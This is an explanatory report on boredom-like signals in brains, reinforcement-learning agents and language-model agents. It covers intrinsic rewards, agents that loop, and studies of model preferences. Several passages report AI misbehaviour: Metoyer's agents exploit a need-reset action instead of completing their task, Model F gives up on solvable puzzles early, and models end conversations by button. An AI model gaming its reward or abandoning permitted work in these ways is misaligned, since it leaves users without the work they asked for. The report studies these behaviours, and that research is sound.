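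Adaptive gain theory offers a more specific mechanism involving the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that release noradrenaline throughout the brain, changing how strongly other cells respond to their inputs. *Neuroethology of reward and decision making* describes recordings from monkeys that suggest three patterns of activity. When a monkey is absorbed in a task, the cells fire at a moderate background rate, with short bursts in response to events that matter to the task. When it is distractible and making mistakes, the background rate is high. When it is sleepy, the rate is low and the bursts disappear.

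According to the theory, cells in the locus coeruleus shift from bursts to steady high activity when the current task is no longer worth much. This makes the animal more responsive to other things and so more likely to explore. The anterior cingulate cortex, which projects strongly to the locus coeruleus, may supply information about recent rewards. The shift resembles what boredom is supposed to do, since it ends one activity without specifying the next.

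An experiment on rats supports part of this account. In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, researchers trained rats to collect rewards from three arms of a maze, then moved the rewards without warning. In a small group of rats, they suppressed the cells that carry noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus to the anterior cingulate cortex. These rats persisted with their old behaviour after the rewards moved. Because the researchers suppressed this pathway directly, the experiment shows that it helps animals give up behaviour that has stopped working.

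A rat that finds an arm empty has failed, though, which isn't the same as being bored. The proofreader's list is boring even though her method still works. To connect the pathway with boredom, researchers would have to show that it also responds when a task still yields rewards but has become monotonous.

It is also hard to tell from the theory which pattern of locus coeruleus activity would correspond to boredom. A restless, bored person looking for something else to do resembles the distractible monkey, which had high activity, while a bored person nodding off over a report resembles the sleepy monkey, which had almost none. People reading the dull text about soil reported becoming both more restless and more sleepy, so they may have moved between the two states.

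## How have programs been given a boredom signal?

Researchers who build a boredom signal into a program know exactly what it measures, and they can remove it to see what changes. Most such programs use reinforcement learning, with an intrinsic reward added to the reward for the task. An intrinsic reward is one that a program gives itself for novelty or learning, apart from success at its assigned task:

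*Total reward* = *task reward* + *β* × *intrinsic reward*

where *β* sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. In these programs, boredom usually means that the intrinsic reward for an activity has run out, so the agent turns to something else.

### Schmidhuber's controllers

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early boredom signal for programs in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). His program has a controller that chooses actions and a world model that predicts the next observation. The controller receives a reward whenever the prediction is wrong, so it learns to seek out situations that the world model predicts badly. The world model then learns from those situations and makes smaller errors, which reduces the reward. Schmidhuber described the controller as getting "bored" at this point because it moves on to parts of its environment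 that are still unpredictable.

In a second paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber pointed out a flaw. The world model will keep making errors about random things however much it learns, so the controller keeps collecting rewards for watching them and never gets bored.

Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, summarises an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave curious agents a television and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still found the task's reward.

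Schmidhuber's solution was to reward learning progress, the rate at which an agent's predictions improve. The invented figures below show average prediction error on three tasks after different amounts of practice, with the improvement since the previous session in brackets.

| Practice sessions | Mastered task | Learnable task | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 2 (0) | 36 (24) | 50 (0) |
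| 2 | 2 (0) | 20 (16) | 50 (0) |
| 3 | 2 (0) | 10 (10) | 50 (0) |
| 4 | 2 (0) | 4 (6) | 50 (0) |
| 5 | 2 (0) | 2 (2) | 50 (0) |

An agent rewarded for errors would start with the learnable task, where the error is 60. After one session that error falls to 36, so the agent would switch to the noise and stay there. An agent rewarded for progress would get nothing from the noise or the mastered task, and would stay with the learnable task until it had little left to learn. This is closer to how people reacted in the number-guessing experiment, where the learnable pattern bored them least.

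Schmidhuber added a network that estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation. The intrinsic reward is the change in that estimate after the world model learns something. The controller learns which actions tend to produce such changes, and sometimes acts at random to try others.

Schmidhuber tested the program in a small world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were predictable and others random. The world model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration, because the controller concentrated on states where the model could still improve. But he didn't compare the program with the earlier one that rewarded errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the new reward.

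### Measuring progress when errors fluctuate

In practice, the error on a noisy task varies between sessions. If it was 58 in one and 43 in the next, a simple program would record progress of 15 where there was none. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reduces this problem by training a second network to estimate the average error the previous version of the world model would make. The reward is this expected error minus the current model's actual error, so lucky and unlucky results should roughly cancel out.

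They compared their method with several others in a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 positions, where the agents had no task except to explore. Agents rewarded for learning progress visited more of the maze than any of the others when one wall flickered randomly, or when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random picture. Without noise, agents rewarded for finding unfamiliar views did slightly better.

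The drawback of rewarding learning progress was clearer in a second test, which used a car in a hilly landscape. Without noise, the learning-progress agents covered 77% of the possible positions and speeds, compared with 91% for the best alternative. With a source of noise available, they covered 67%, compared with 61% for the best alternative. A method that rewards prediction errors fell from 91% without noise to 13% with it. Compared with that method, rewarding learning progress seems to give up some exploration in predictable environments in return for much better protection against noise. However, these figures are averages over only five runs, and the learning-progress results varied a lot from run to run.

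### A thrower and a catcher

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) give boredom a more explicit role in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*. They compare their program to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog learns where the child usually throws and loses interest as similar throws become predictable, so the child has to invent new ones.

The program has two predictors. Its forward model predicts the next state from the present state and the agent's action. Its meta-model, which corresponds to the dog, predicts the next state without knowing the action, so it can only learn what usually happens given the agent's habits. The algorithm then works as follows:

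1. The agent acts, and the forward model learns from what happens.
2. The program measures the gap between the two predictions, which is large when knowing the action makes a big difference to what one would expect.
3. The meta-model learns from the same experience, which narrows the gap. Yu and colleagues call this devaluation and identify it with boredom, because the outcome has become less informative.
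4. The agent receives an intrinsic reward equal to the amount by which the gap has narrowed.
5. The agent estimates how much reward of this kind each state will lead to, and adjusts its policy to get more of it. This is the program's curiosity.

The gap is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*Gap* = *D*ₖₗ [ *P*(*s*′ | *a*, *s*) ‖ *Q*(*s*′ | *s*) ]

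where *s* is the present state, *a* is the action, *s*′ is the next state, *P* is the forward model's prediction and *Q* is the meta-model's.

Suppose the forward model gives a probability of 1 to a push to the right taking the agent to a particular place, and the meta-model gives it a probability of 1/4. The gap is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the meta-model learns to raise its probability to 1/2, the gap shrinks to 1 bit and the agent earns a reward of 1. If the probability then rises to 0.8, the agent earns another 0.68. Soon pushing right offers almost no further reward, and to earn more the agent has to do something that the meta-model doesn't predict well.

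The reward depends on the gap getting smaller. Yu and colleagues argue that if the agent earned reward for the size of the gap itself, it would end up repeating a single action.

### What the simulations found

Yu and colleagues tested the program in a simulated landscape where one point attracted the agent and others repelled it. The agent had no task and spent 30,000 steps collecting experience. Its forward model then trained on that experience for another 30,000 steps. The researchers then measured how accurately the model predicted the effects of actions across the whole landscape. They compared six versions, running each 128 times.

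| Version | What guided its actions | Final prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal data | Nothing; it learned from an even sample of all states and actions | 0.84% |
| Boredom and curiosity | Reward for narrowing the gap | 1.24% |
| Learning progress | Reward for improvements in the forward model | 1.29% |
| Borrowed rewards | Rewards drawn at random from those the full program had received at the same step | 1.30% |
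| Random rewards | Random numbers with an average of zero | 1.63% |
| Random walk | Nothing; it acted at random | 22.1% |

The boredom version did better than the learning-progress version by about 0.05 percentage points, a statistically clear but very small difference. The random walk did far worse than any other version, but we can learn little about boredom from this, because even meaningless random rewards reduced the error to 1.63%. The random walk tended to get stuck near the attracting point. Random rewards changed the agent's policy, which was apparently enough to take it elsewhere.

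The landscape also contained no randomness, so the simulations didn't test whether the program would avoid a noisy television. In principle it might, because if the noise doesn't depend on the program's actions, both predictors can learn the same probabilities and the gap between them will close. The program also had no task, so the results show that it learns about its surroundings, but not that boredom would help it achieve anything else.

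### Novelty bonuses

Many programs use a simpler reward for novelty. Count-based methods give the agent a bonus for reaching states it has rarely visited, much as the upper-confidence-bound rule favors actions it has rarely tried. A common bonus is 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of visits. In a video game, the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice, so in 2016 Bellemare and colleagues devised a "pseudo-count", which is inferred from how much a predictive model's probability for a screen rises after the model is updated on that screen.

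Prediction-based methods reward prediction errors, as Schmidhuber's first program did, but use errors meant to be less affected by noise. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues counted only errors about features of the scene that the agent could control. In 2018, Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of another whose settings are random and fixed, and the errors tend to be larger for unfamiliar observations. Hou and colleagues tested versions of both methods with the car, and both explored much less when noise was available.

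Such rewards can favour the wrong behaviour even if the agent maximises them perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* using a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then turns off the display. The other keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows.

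A reward for surprise favours the display, although the agent has nothing to learn from it. A count-based bonus also favours the display when summed over 64 or more steps. A reward for information about the machine's type favours finding out about the alarm, if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Rewards for learning can also go wrong. Viteri and colleagues consider rewarding an agent for the size of each change in its beliefs. Two of these rewards favour learning three facts one at a time over learning the same three and a fourth all at once, because several small changes can add up to a larger total than a single big change.

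### Exploration bonuses for language models

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that end in a correct answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that exploration is difficult here because the model gets no reward for intermediate steps and may have to find a rare sequence of many steps before it gets any. Models also tend to settle too early on one way of solving problems, and a novelty bonus can keep them trying others.

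Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a language model for solutions that it finds surprising itself. Their measure is

*B* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*ₜ

where *T* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the solution, and *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to each one before writing it. Nonsense is surprising too, so they limit the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward:

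*Total reward* = *r* + *ω* × min(|*r*| / *κ*, *αB*)

*r* is the reward for a correct answer or the penalty for a wrong one, *κ* sets the limit, *α* scales the surprise, and *ω* is a weight that falls during training. A surprising correct solution gets a larger reward than a familiar one, and a confident mistake gets a larger penalty than a hesitant one. The limit keeps a wrong answer from getting a positive reward just for being unusual.

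Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on four other sets. Its average score was 48.2% with ordinary training and 50.6% with the bonus. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the bonus raised the score from 20.8% to 23.3%, a modest gain equal to less than one of the 30 questions. The share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%, as one would expect if the model was trying more varied solutions.

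The bonus raised the average score only when its weight was reduced during training. With a constant weight, the score was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the shape of the reduction, and keeping it high at first and then dropping it abruptly worked best. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that disappeared during ordinary training.

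Dai and colleagues had first tried counting how often the model produced similar solutions. They converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and sorted these lists into groups, but most fell into the same few groups, so the counts were a poor measure of novelty. *ExTra* (2026) also represents the meaning of solutions as numbers, but measures the distance between them instead of grouping them.

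In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate visit counts with simulated coin flips. Each time the model reaches a given point in a solution, a second network learns to predict a new set of random values, each either +1 or −1. Because the values are random, its best prediction for each position in the set is the average across visits. After one visit, each average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After *n* visits, the expected square is 1/*n*, so a small output means that the point is familiar.

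Zhang and colleagues add these values over the whole solution and take the square root of the total, so a solution with 100 completely new steps gets a bonus of 10. Adding up a separate bonus of 1 for each step would give 100 and encourage the model to write long solutions for their own sake. They also discard weak or isolated bonuses and those for irrelevant text, such as computer code in a mathematics problem where the model can't run it. They report better results than strong baselines in mathematics and in writing database queries.

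Other methods reward different kinds of exploration. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives extra credit where the model is uncertain about its next word, and this credit shrinks as the model becomes more confident. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the model for looking things up in a textbook, but only if it then solves the problem. Without this bonus, the model has less reason to consult the textbook as it gets better at solving problems by itself.

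### When the signal hurts

These signals are most useful when the task gives little reward and the agent's surroundings contain something it can learn. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent has to perform a long sequence of actions before it scores any points. Hou and colleagues found that agents rewarded for learning progress did reasonably well within 20 million steps, while the methods they were compared with took more than 40 million. This intrinsic reward declined as the agents became familiar with one part of the game, then jumped when they reached a new one.

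A boredom signal can hurt if it directs the agent towards noise, stays strong after exploration has stopped being useful, or is easy for the agent to switch off. Metoyer studied a reward that resembles boredom as described by theories based on a desired level of engagement. The agents had needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. These needs grew over time, and the agents earned reward by satisfying them. Their task was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

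The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that immediately reset all three needs to zero. An agent that gave up on the task and only satisfied its needs could earn at most 0.75 in one attempt, and every layout Metoyer checked had a solution that earned more. The best policy was to reset the needs once or twice and still reach the goal, but the learning algorithm failed to find it.

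In one set of 20 runs, agents with no needs solved the task 11 times, while those that could reset their needs solved it once. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, agents that could reset their needs succeeded in every run. Metoyer also found that the needs did not improve exploration after accounting for the fact that picking up the key and opening the door were steps in the task.

### Training and working

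Most exploration bonuses for language models operate only during training. The bonus used by Dai and colleagues affects which solutions the model learns to produce, but the finished model doesn't need to calculate it. If that model took over the proofreader's list, the bonus wouldn't change as the names became monotonous. The model might still have learned to try more varied methods, but that preference for variety wouldn't be boredom.

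Schmidhuber's controller keeps learning while it acts, so a fading reward changes its behavior, but only through learning. If the controller stopped learning, it would also stop getting bored. Metoyer's agents could respond more directly because they observed their current needs. Even after training, such an agent could look for a new view when its need for one was high. The robot with built-in frustration and boredom signals also used them while it was working.

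*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses a bonus at both stages. The bonus measures how much a response differs from others, using the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The bonus can make a finished model's answers to a question more varied, but a long task can become stale even if each question in it has only one good answer.

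## Do language-model agents show anything like boredom?

A trained language model usually has no built-in boredom signal, but it could have learned something similar from the many descriptions of boredom in human writing, or from training on long tasks, which might reward it for dropping methods that don't work. Signs of this could appear when agents fail at long tasks, when they have nothing to do, or when researchers ask them which tasks they prefer.

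If a control signal causes a model to complain at line 900 of the proofreader's list, the model should also start working differently, perhaps by trying another method or checking less carefully. If the complaint reflects a stated preference, the model would probably have ranked the list below other work before reading the first name. If the model is only imitating people, it may complain without changing how it works.

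### Agents that get stuck

An agent with a working boredom signal shouldn't keep repeating something that achieves nothing. In January 2026, government testers from several countries reported how often two agents did this (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The agents ran on openly available models, labeled Model E and Model F. They had to find a hidden string of characters in each of 79 cybersecurity puzzles from Intercode and 40 much harder ones from Cybench. Each agent tried each puzzle ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

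| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the same tool call, worded identically, three or more turns running | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Attempts with nearly the same reasoning in consecutive turns | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed attempts in which the agent gave up | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Failed Cybench attempts that used up all the tokens | About 81% | 19% |

Model E behaved as expected for an agent with no boredom signal. It often restated a failed plan and tried it again, like a forager staying in a depleted patch. Doubling its token limit to 5 million made almost no difference to its success on Cybench.

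Model F quit much sooner, using a tool for giving up. Something in the model may have been tracking how badly the task was going, but this looks more like frustration than boredom, because the agent had a definite goal, an obstacle, and no other task to turn to. Some of its exits may also have been sensible, since a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The wording of the prompt also affected how often Model F gave up. When the prompt asked for more explicit reasoning, it did so in about 30 to 33% of failed attempts.

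Giving up early didn't make Model F more successful. In one set of runs, it solved about 57% of the Intercode puzzles, compared with 68% for Model E. An agent with other work to do might still gain from leaving a hopeless puzzle, but this test couldn't have shown that because it counted only solved puzzles, not time saved.

The measure of stagnant reasoning is also fairly crude. The testers compared consecutive passages of reasoning by dividing what the two had in common by everything that appeared in either:

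*Similarity* = shared items / all distinct items

A score above 0.75 counted as stagnant. If the items are words, two passages of 40 different words each that share 35 would score 35/45, or 0.78. One of Model E's flagged passages came from an agent that was trying to stop. At turn 71 it wrote that it was giving up because the system wasn't responding, but it was still there at turn 72 and wrote practically the same thing.

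More varied behaviour doesn't by itself solve the problem. The testers raised Model E's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of different tool calls rose by about 142%, but the model's average score fell by about 39%. A useful boredom signal would add variety when the current approach stops working, whereas a higher temperature adds it all the time, even when that approach is working.

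### Why a failed call comes back

Part of the problem may be that language models tend to copy from their own transcripts. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this in August 2026 with six small models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. The models worked in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan put a faulty tool call into the transcript, for instance one with a required detail missing, followed by the error message. He then measured how the record of the failure changed the model's probability of writing the same call again:

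*Change* = log *P*(failed call | transcript with the failure) − log *P*(failed call | transcript before it)

All six models became more likely to choose a call after it had failed, although error messages are meant to have the opposite effect. On average, the probability of choosing the failed call from a set of four rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always wrote their most probable next token, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

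To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. For the smallest model, the total change was 23.9 in natural-log units. The presence of the call in the transcript accounted for 21.7 of this, and the information that it had failed added the other 2.2. Across the six models, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test, with faulty computer programs, the error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the mistake, but copying easily outweighed this.

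Gumaan cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found that the more often a sentence has already appeared, the more likely it is to recur. A loop could therefore strengthen itself, which is roughly the opposite of what boredom should do.

It isn't clear how far this applies to large models. In each model family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the larger model showed the weaker effect. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan presents the estimate mainly to argue against relying on it.

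Larger models also get into loops. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave an agent 20 moves to free one particular part of a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. In a simulated version, they sometimes told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the opposite of what its move had done. With accurate reports, it solved the puzzle 23% of the time. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded about 2.85 times as often, or roughly 66% of the time.

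Zenkri and Brock link the improvement to repetition. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three moves occurred twice in one attempt. Loops were about 26% less common when 40% of the reports were false than when all were accurate, and conditions with more loops tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of −0.69). The false reports may have helped by interrupting sequences the model would otherwise have repeated, and an internal boredom signal might do the same. But there were only 30 attempts at each level of noise, and false reports change the information the model has about the puzzle as well as how often it repeats itself.

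More recent models can still stall. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) found that their agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, even though the agents' instructions warned against endless loops of replies. Clearing the agents' working context every hour helped. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, but the researchers don't give a stalling rate comparable with those for Models E and F. They used the newer Claude Opus 5 only to judge how playful the agents were, so the results don't show whether it also stalls.

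### Agents with nothing to do

Any tendency to tire of things might be easier to see in an idle agent, which has to find its own activity, than in a failing one, which has a task to return to. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note that became its input for the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly.

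Seven of the agents set themselves projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and the other seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One o3 agent read about ant colonies, invented a variation on an ant-inspired search algorithm, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program it had no way to run. A Gemini agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and designed a better test.

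All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. This looks more like a lasting tendency in each model than a response to how an activity was going. Szeider set the temperature low for models that had that setting, which would also make repeated runs more alike.

The instructions also strongly influenced the agents' behavior. They described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", told it that it could do what it wanted and had to choose proactively what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!". An agent that explored may just have been following these instructions. The software also compared the agent's notes across cycles and warned it when they became too similar. This warning is in effect an external boredom signal, although it rarely appeared in runs as short as ten cycles. No agent complained about its limited tools or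 its interrupted existence.

Szeider also tested how far self-reports can be trusted. After an agent's tenth cycle, he replaced its model with another, which inherited the existing history, and asked the new model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Ratings of the same history ranged from 1 to 9. GPT-5 gave its own histories an average of 1, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same histories an average of 7.3. A statement such as "I am bored" may therefore reflect how a model tends to describe such transcripts more than anything that happened while the agent was working. Szeider attributes the behaviour to training on human text.

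### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues gave their agents much more time and a world to act in. Each of 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 controlled a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. For thirty hours it had no assigned task. Every hour the island reset and the agent lost its working context but kept the notes it had written. Whenever it stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

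The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out patterns, tested the physics of their world and invented versions of bowling and basketball. But the file describing their character included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." This seems to make the result almost worthless as evidence of boredom, because an agent that has read these lines might switch activities to stay in character.

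The researchers ran five more agents without the file and with shorter general instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the file to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and both groups did a much narrower range of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern. Telling a model that it gets bored easily therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for varied behaviour. However, with five agents in each group, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and the agents without the file still received the message urging them to continue.

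An agent can seek variety without being bored. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, one of the Opus agents drew a figure on the ground, such as a butterfly, an anchor or a sailboat. At the start of a session, it would read its list of past figures and choose one that wasn't there. This works much like a count-based novelty bonus, except that the agent kept the count in a text file. The agent preferred new figures, but there is little sign that it tired of drawing.

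A boredom signal might also have helped the same agent. Early on, it wrongly concluded that jumping was useless and wrote in its notes that "Climbing is a dead end". It never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours, although all the other agents recorded how to do it. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, growing uncertainty would eventually have made another attempt worthwhile. But the agent had recorded its mistake as a verified fact, so it had no reason to check again.

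The hourly resets make the timing of changes hard to interpret. From about the fifteenth hour, another agent made a different pattern every hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations. It may have moved on from each pattern because it had nothing more to gain from it, or because the hour was up and the cubes had been reset. If agents had a boredom signal, they would be expected to switch when an activity stopped teaching them anything, even in the middle of a session. Researchers could test this with the existing recordings by comparing when agents made discoveries with when they switched activities.

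Some agents also spent time doing nothing. After building a spiral galaxy, one agent wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then answered each request to continue with a single full stop. Nothing in these replies suggests that the agent wanted something to do, so its behaviour is closer to contentment or apathy than to boredom, if any of these words applies.

### Does dull work score badly?

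The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure which tasks models like. Richard Ren and colleagues define "functional wellbeing" by whether a model behaves as though an experience is good or bad for it, without taking a position on whether it feels anything. Their measures include the model's choices between experiences, its self-reports, the tone of its replies and its use of a button that ends the conversation. The study covered 56 models, according to Fortune (2026).

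| Type of interaction | Score |
|---|---|
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Formatting data | +0.50 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Producing low-quality text for search engines | −1.17 |
| A user trying to get round the model's safeguards | −1.63 |

Tedious tasks score below zero, as expected if models disliked dull work. But formatting data, which most office workers would call tedious, gets a clearly positive score, closer to coding than to the tasks labelled tedious. Perhaps formatting requests are short and have an obvious use, while the tedious ones are long or pointless. The models may also be reacting to how a request describes the work, in which case calling the same spreadsheet "a mind-numbing chore" instead of "data to format" could lower its score.

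Search-engine text scores much lower than tedious work, which suggests that dullness isn't the main thing models react to. Such text is often repetitive, but people also regard it as worthless or mildly dishonest. The low score would fit a theory based on meaning better than one based on monotony. It would also fit a model that has learned which kinds of work people look down on.

Averages like these show how a model responds to a kind of task, not how its response changes during one. A model that gives the proofreader's list the same low score at name 10 and name 1,900 shows a stable preference against it. To find evidence of boredom, researchers would have to repeat these measurements throughout a long task and compare them with measurements from an equally long task with new material throughout.

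The best evidence that the scores have a function comes from giving models a button to end conversations. The Center for AI Safety reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can, so the scores are related to behaviour as well as to words. But threats and attempts to get round safeguards score far below tedious work, so they could account for most of the link between low scores and leaving. Models may also have learned in training to end abusive conversations. A more informative test would be whether a model presses the button during a harmless but tedious task, and whether it takes longer to press it when the task is more varied.

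Repeated rejection is another feature of grinding work. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a history of rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing, and the resulting state predicts how the model acts in situations that matter for safety. This state is closer to a control signal than a fixed preference is, because it depends on what has happened to the model. However, an agent whose drafts are repeatedly rejected is failing as well as repeating itself. To separate the effects of failure and repetition, an experiment would need a group of agents that did the same repetitive revisions but were told each time that the work was good.

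### Imitation and function

The Center for AI Safety also searched for the inputs that models prefer most strongly. One input it found for Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, describes sunlight, freshly baked bread, soft grass underfoot and a loved one's hand. The model has never felt grass or smelled bread, so the simplest explanation for its preference is that people write about such things with pleasure and it learned the association from their writing.

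The researchers trained these inputs only on choices between pairs, yet the inputs also changed the models' self-reports and the tone of their replies. They take this as evidence that the different measures share something. It is certainly evidence against each answer being an isolated imitation. But a consistent imitation would have the same effect, since a novelist writing a happy character will make her choices, speech and descriptions of herself happy too.

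The researchers also optimised images pixel by pixel for the strongest effect. The results look like noise to a person, but they shifted the models' behaviour considerably, which is harder to explain as simple borrowing. However, when asked to describe the images, the models reported kittens, baby pandas and smiling women, so the images may have activated the same human associations through a different route.

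*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which assesses this evidence, notes that Ren and colleagues want to capture the "felt" quality of an experience rather than an abstract preference, while remaining agnostic about consciousness. These aims are hard to combine. A model could prefer creative work to tedious work in every test without being in a better state while doing the creative work, just as someone can prefer one charity to another without enjoying either donation.

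A behaviour can also be both imitative and functional, because the first term describes where it came from and the second describes what it does. If a model has learned from human text that people get fed up after an hour of checking names, and so looks for a quicker method after an hour of doing the same, it has a control signal that it learned by imitation. The behaviour is purely imitative if the model's complaint has no effect on its work.

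*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* cites work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who found a "pain direction", a pattern in a model's internal numbers, in 25 models. It responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. Some of the 25 were base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. This suggests that the pattern comes at least partly from human writing. Its origin doesn't settle whether it changes how a model allocates effort, and it may not respond to monotony as it does to rejection.

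### An experiment that could tell them apart

The most useful experiment would vary what an agent could gain from another task while keeping the description of its current task the same. Suppose an agent checks names in batches of 50 and, after each batch, can continue or switch to matching invoices with orders. The instructions describe both jobs in the same neutral terms every time. Only the number of points for a batch of invoices varies, and the agent has to discover it by trying that job.

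| What drives the agent | When the invoices earn more | When the instructions call the list "tedious" |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that tracks opportunity cost | It leaves the list sooner | Little change |
| A fixed preference between kinds of task | Little change | Little change, if it judges by the work itself |
| Imitation that affects only words | Little change | It complains more but works the same way |

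A real agent could show a mix of these simplified cases. Researchers would need to record what the agent says separately from what it does, including when it switches, how many tokens it spends on each name and how many errors it misses. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI welfare in general, combining what models say with behavioural tests that don't depend on their words.

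An agent could pass this test just by comparing points. That would be a control signal in the wide sense but would have little to do with boredom. Two experiments on people suggest stricter tests. Students in Struk's experiment were more bored in a room full of things they weren't allowed to touch. Researchers could show the agent an alternative that is worth many points but that it can't take, and see whether its work on the names gets worse. An agent that only compares available rewards should ignore an option it can't have.

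In the number-guessing experiment by Geana and colleagues, students left games that gave the maximum reward but offered nothing to learn. An agent could face the same choice between a list that earns full points with no effort and one that earns slightly less but contains a pattern it can learn. Its behaviour would be much closer to human boredom if it left the full-points list, but stayed longer when that list still contained something to learn. The instructions would have to avoid mentioning curiosity or exploration, and the agent would have to know that what it learned couldn't raise its later score.

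Researchers need to control separately for transcript length, because a model may have learned that people complain after long periods of dull work. They could give one agent a real history of 900 checked names and another a short summary saying it had checked 900. They could also give the same history to different models, as Szeider did. If the complaints follow the apparent length of the work while the switching follows its actual returns, then the complaints and the allocation of effort have different causes.

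Finally, researchers could look for an internal pattern that grows as a task goes stale, then strengthen or weaken it while keeping the transcript and rewards the same. If weakening it made the agent stay longer on an exhausted task, the pattern would be acting as a boredom signal. If the agent stopped complaining but still left at the same point, the pattern would be responsible only for the model's talk about boredom, and something else would be causing it to leave.

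## Would a boredom signal make AI agents better or worse?

An agent without a boredom signal can use up its whole budget on a method that has stopped working, as Model E often did in the cybersecurity puzzles. But Model F, which gave up sooner, solved fewer puzzles. A useful signal would have to come at the right time and prompt the agent to do something better than what it was already doing.

### From progress to a decision

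The agent would first estimate how much progress it is making per unit of time or computation, then compare this with the rate it expects from its alternatives. Suppose a coding agent earns 100 points for each bug it fixes and has spent a while testing one idea about what causes a bug. The figures below are invented, and a turn is one round of choosing an action and receiving the result.

| Next step | Chance of a fix | Cost in turns | Expected points per turn |
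|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the same idea | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Try a different idea | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Ask a person for help | 90% | 30 | 3 |
| Move on to another bug | 50% | 20 | 2.5 |

The downsides of asking for help include taking up the person's time. The agent should decide when to ask, or when to move on to another bug if nobody is available, by much the same logic as the marginal value theorem. Its chances of fixing the bug are hard to estimate. It can count failing tests, but the count may stay the same while it rules out one cause after another.

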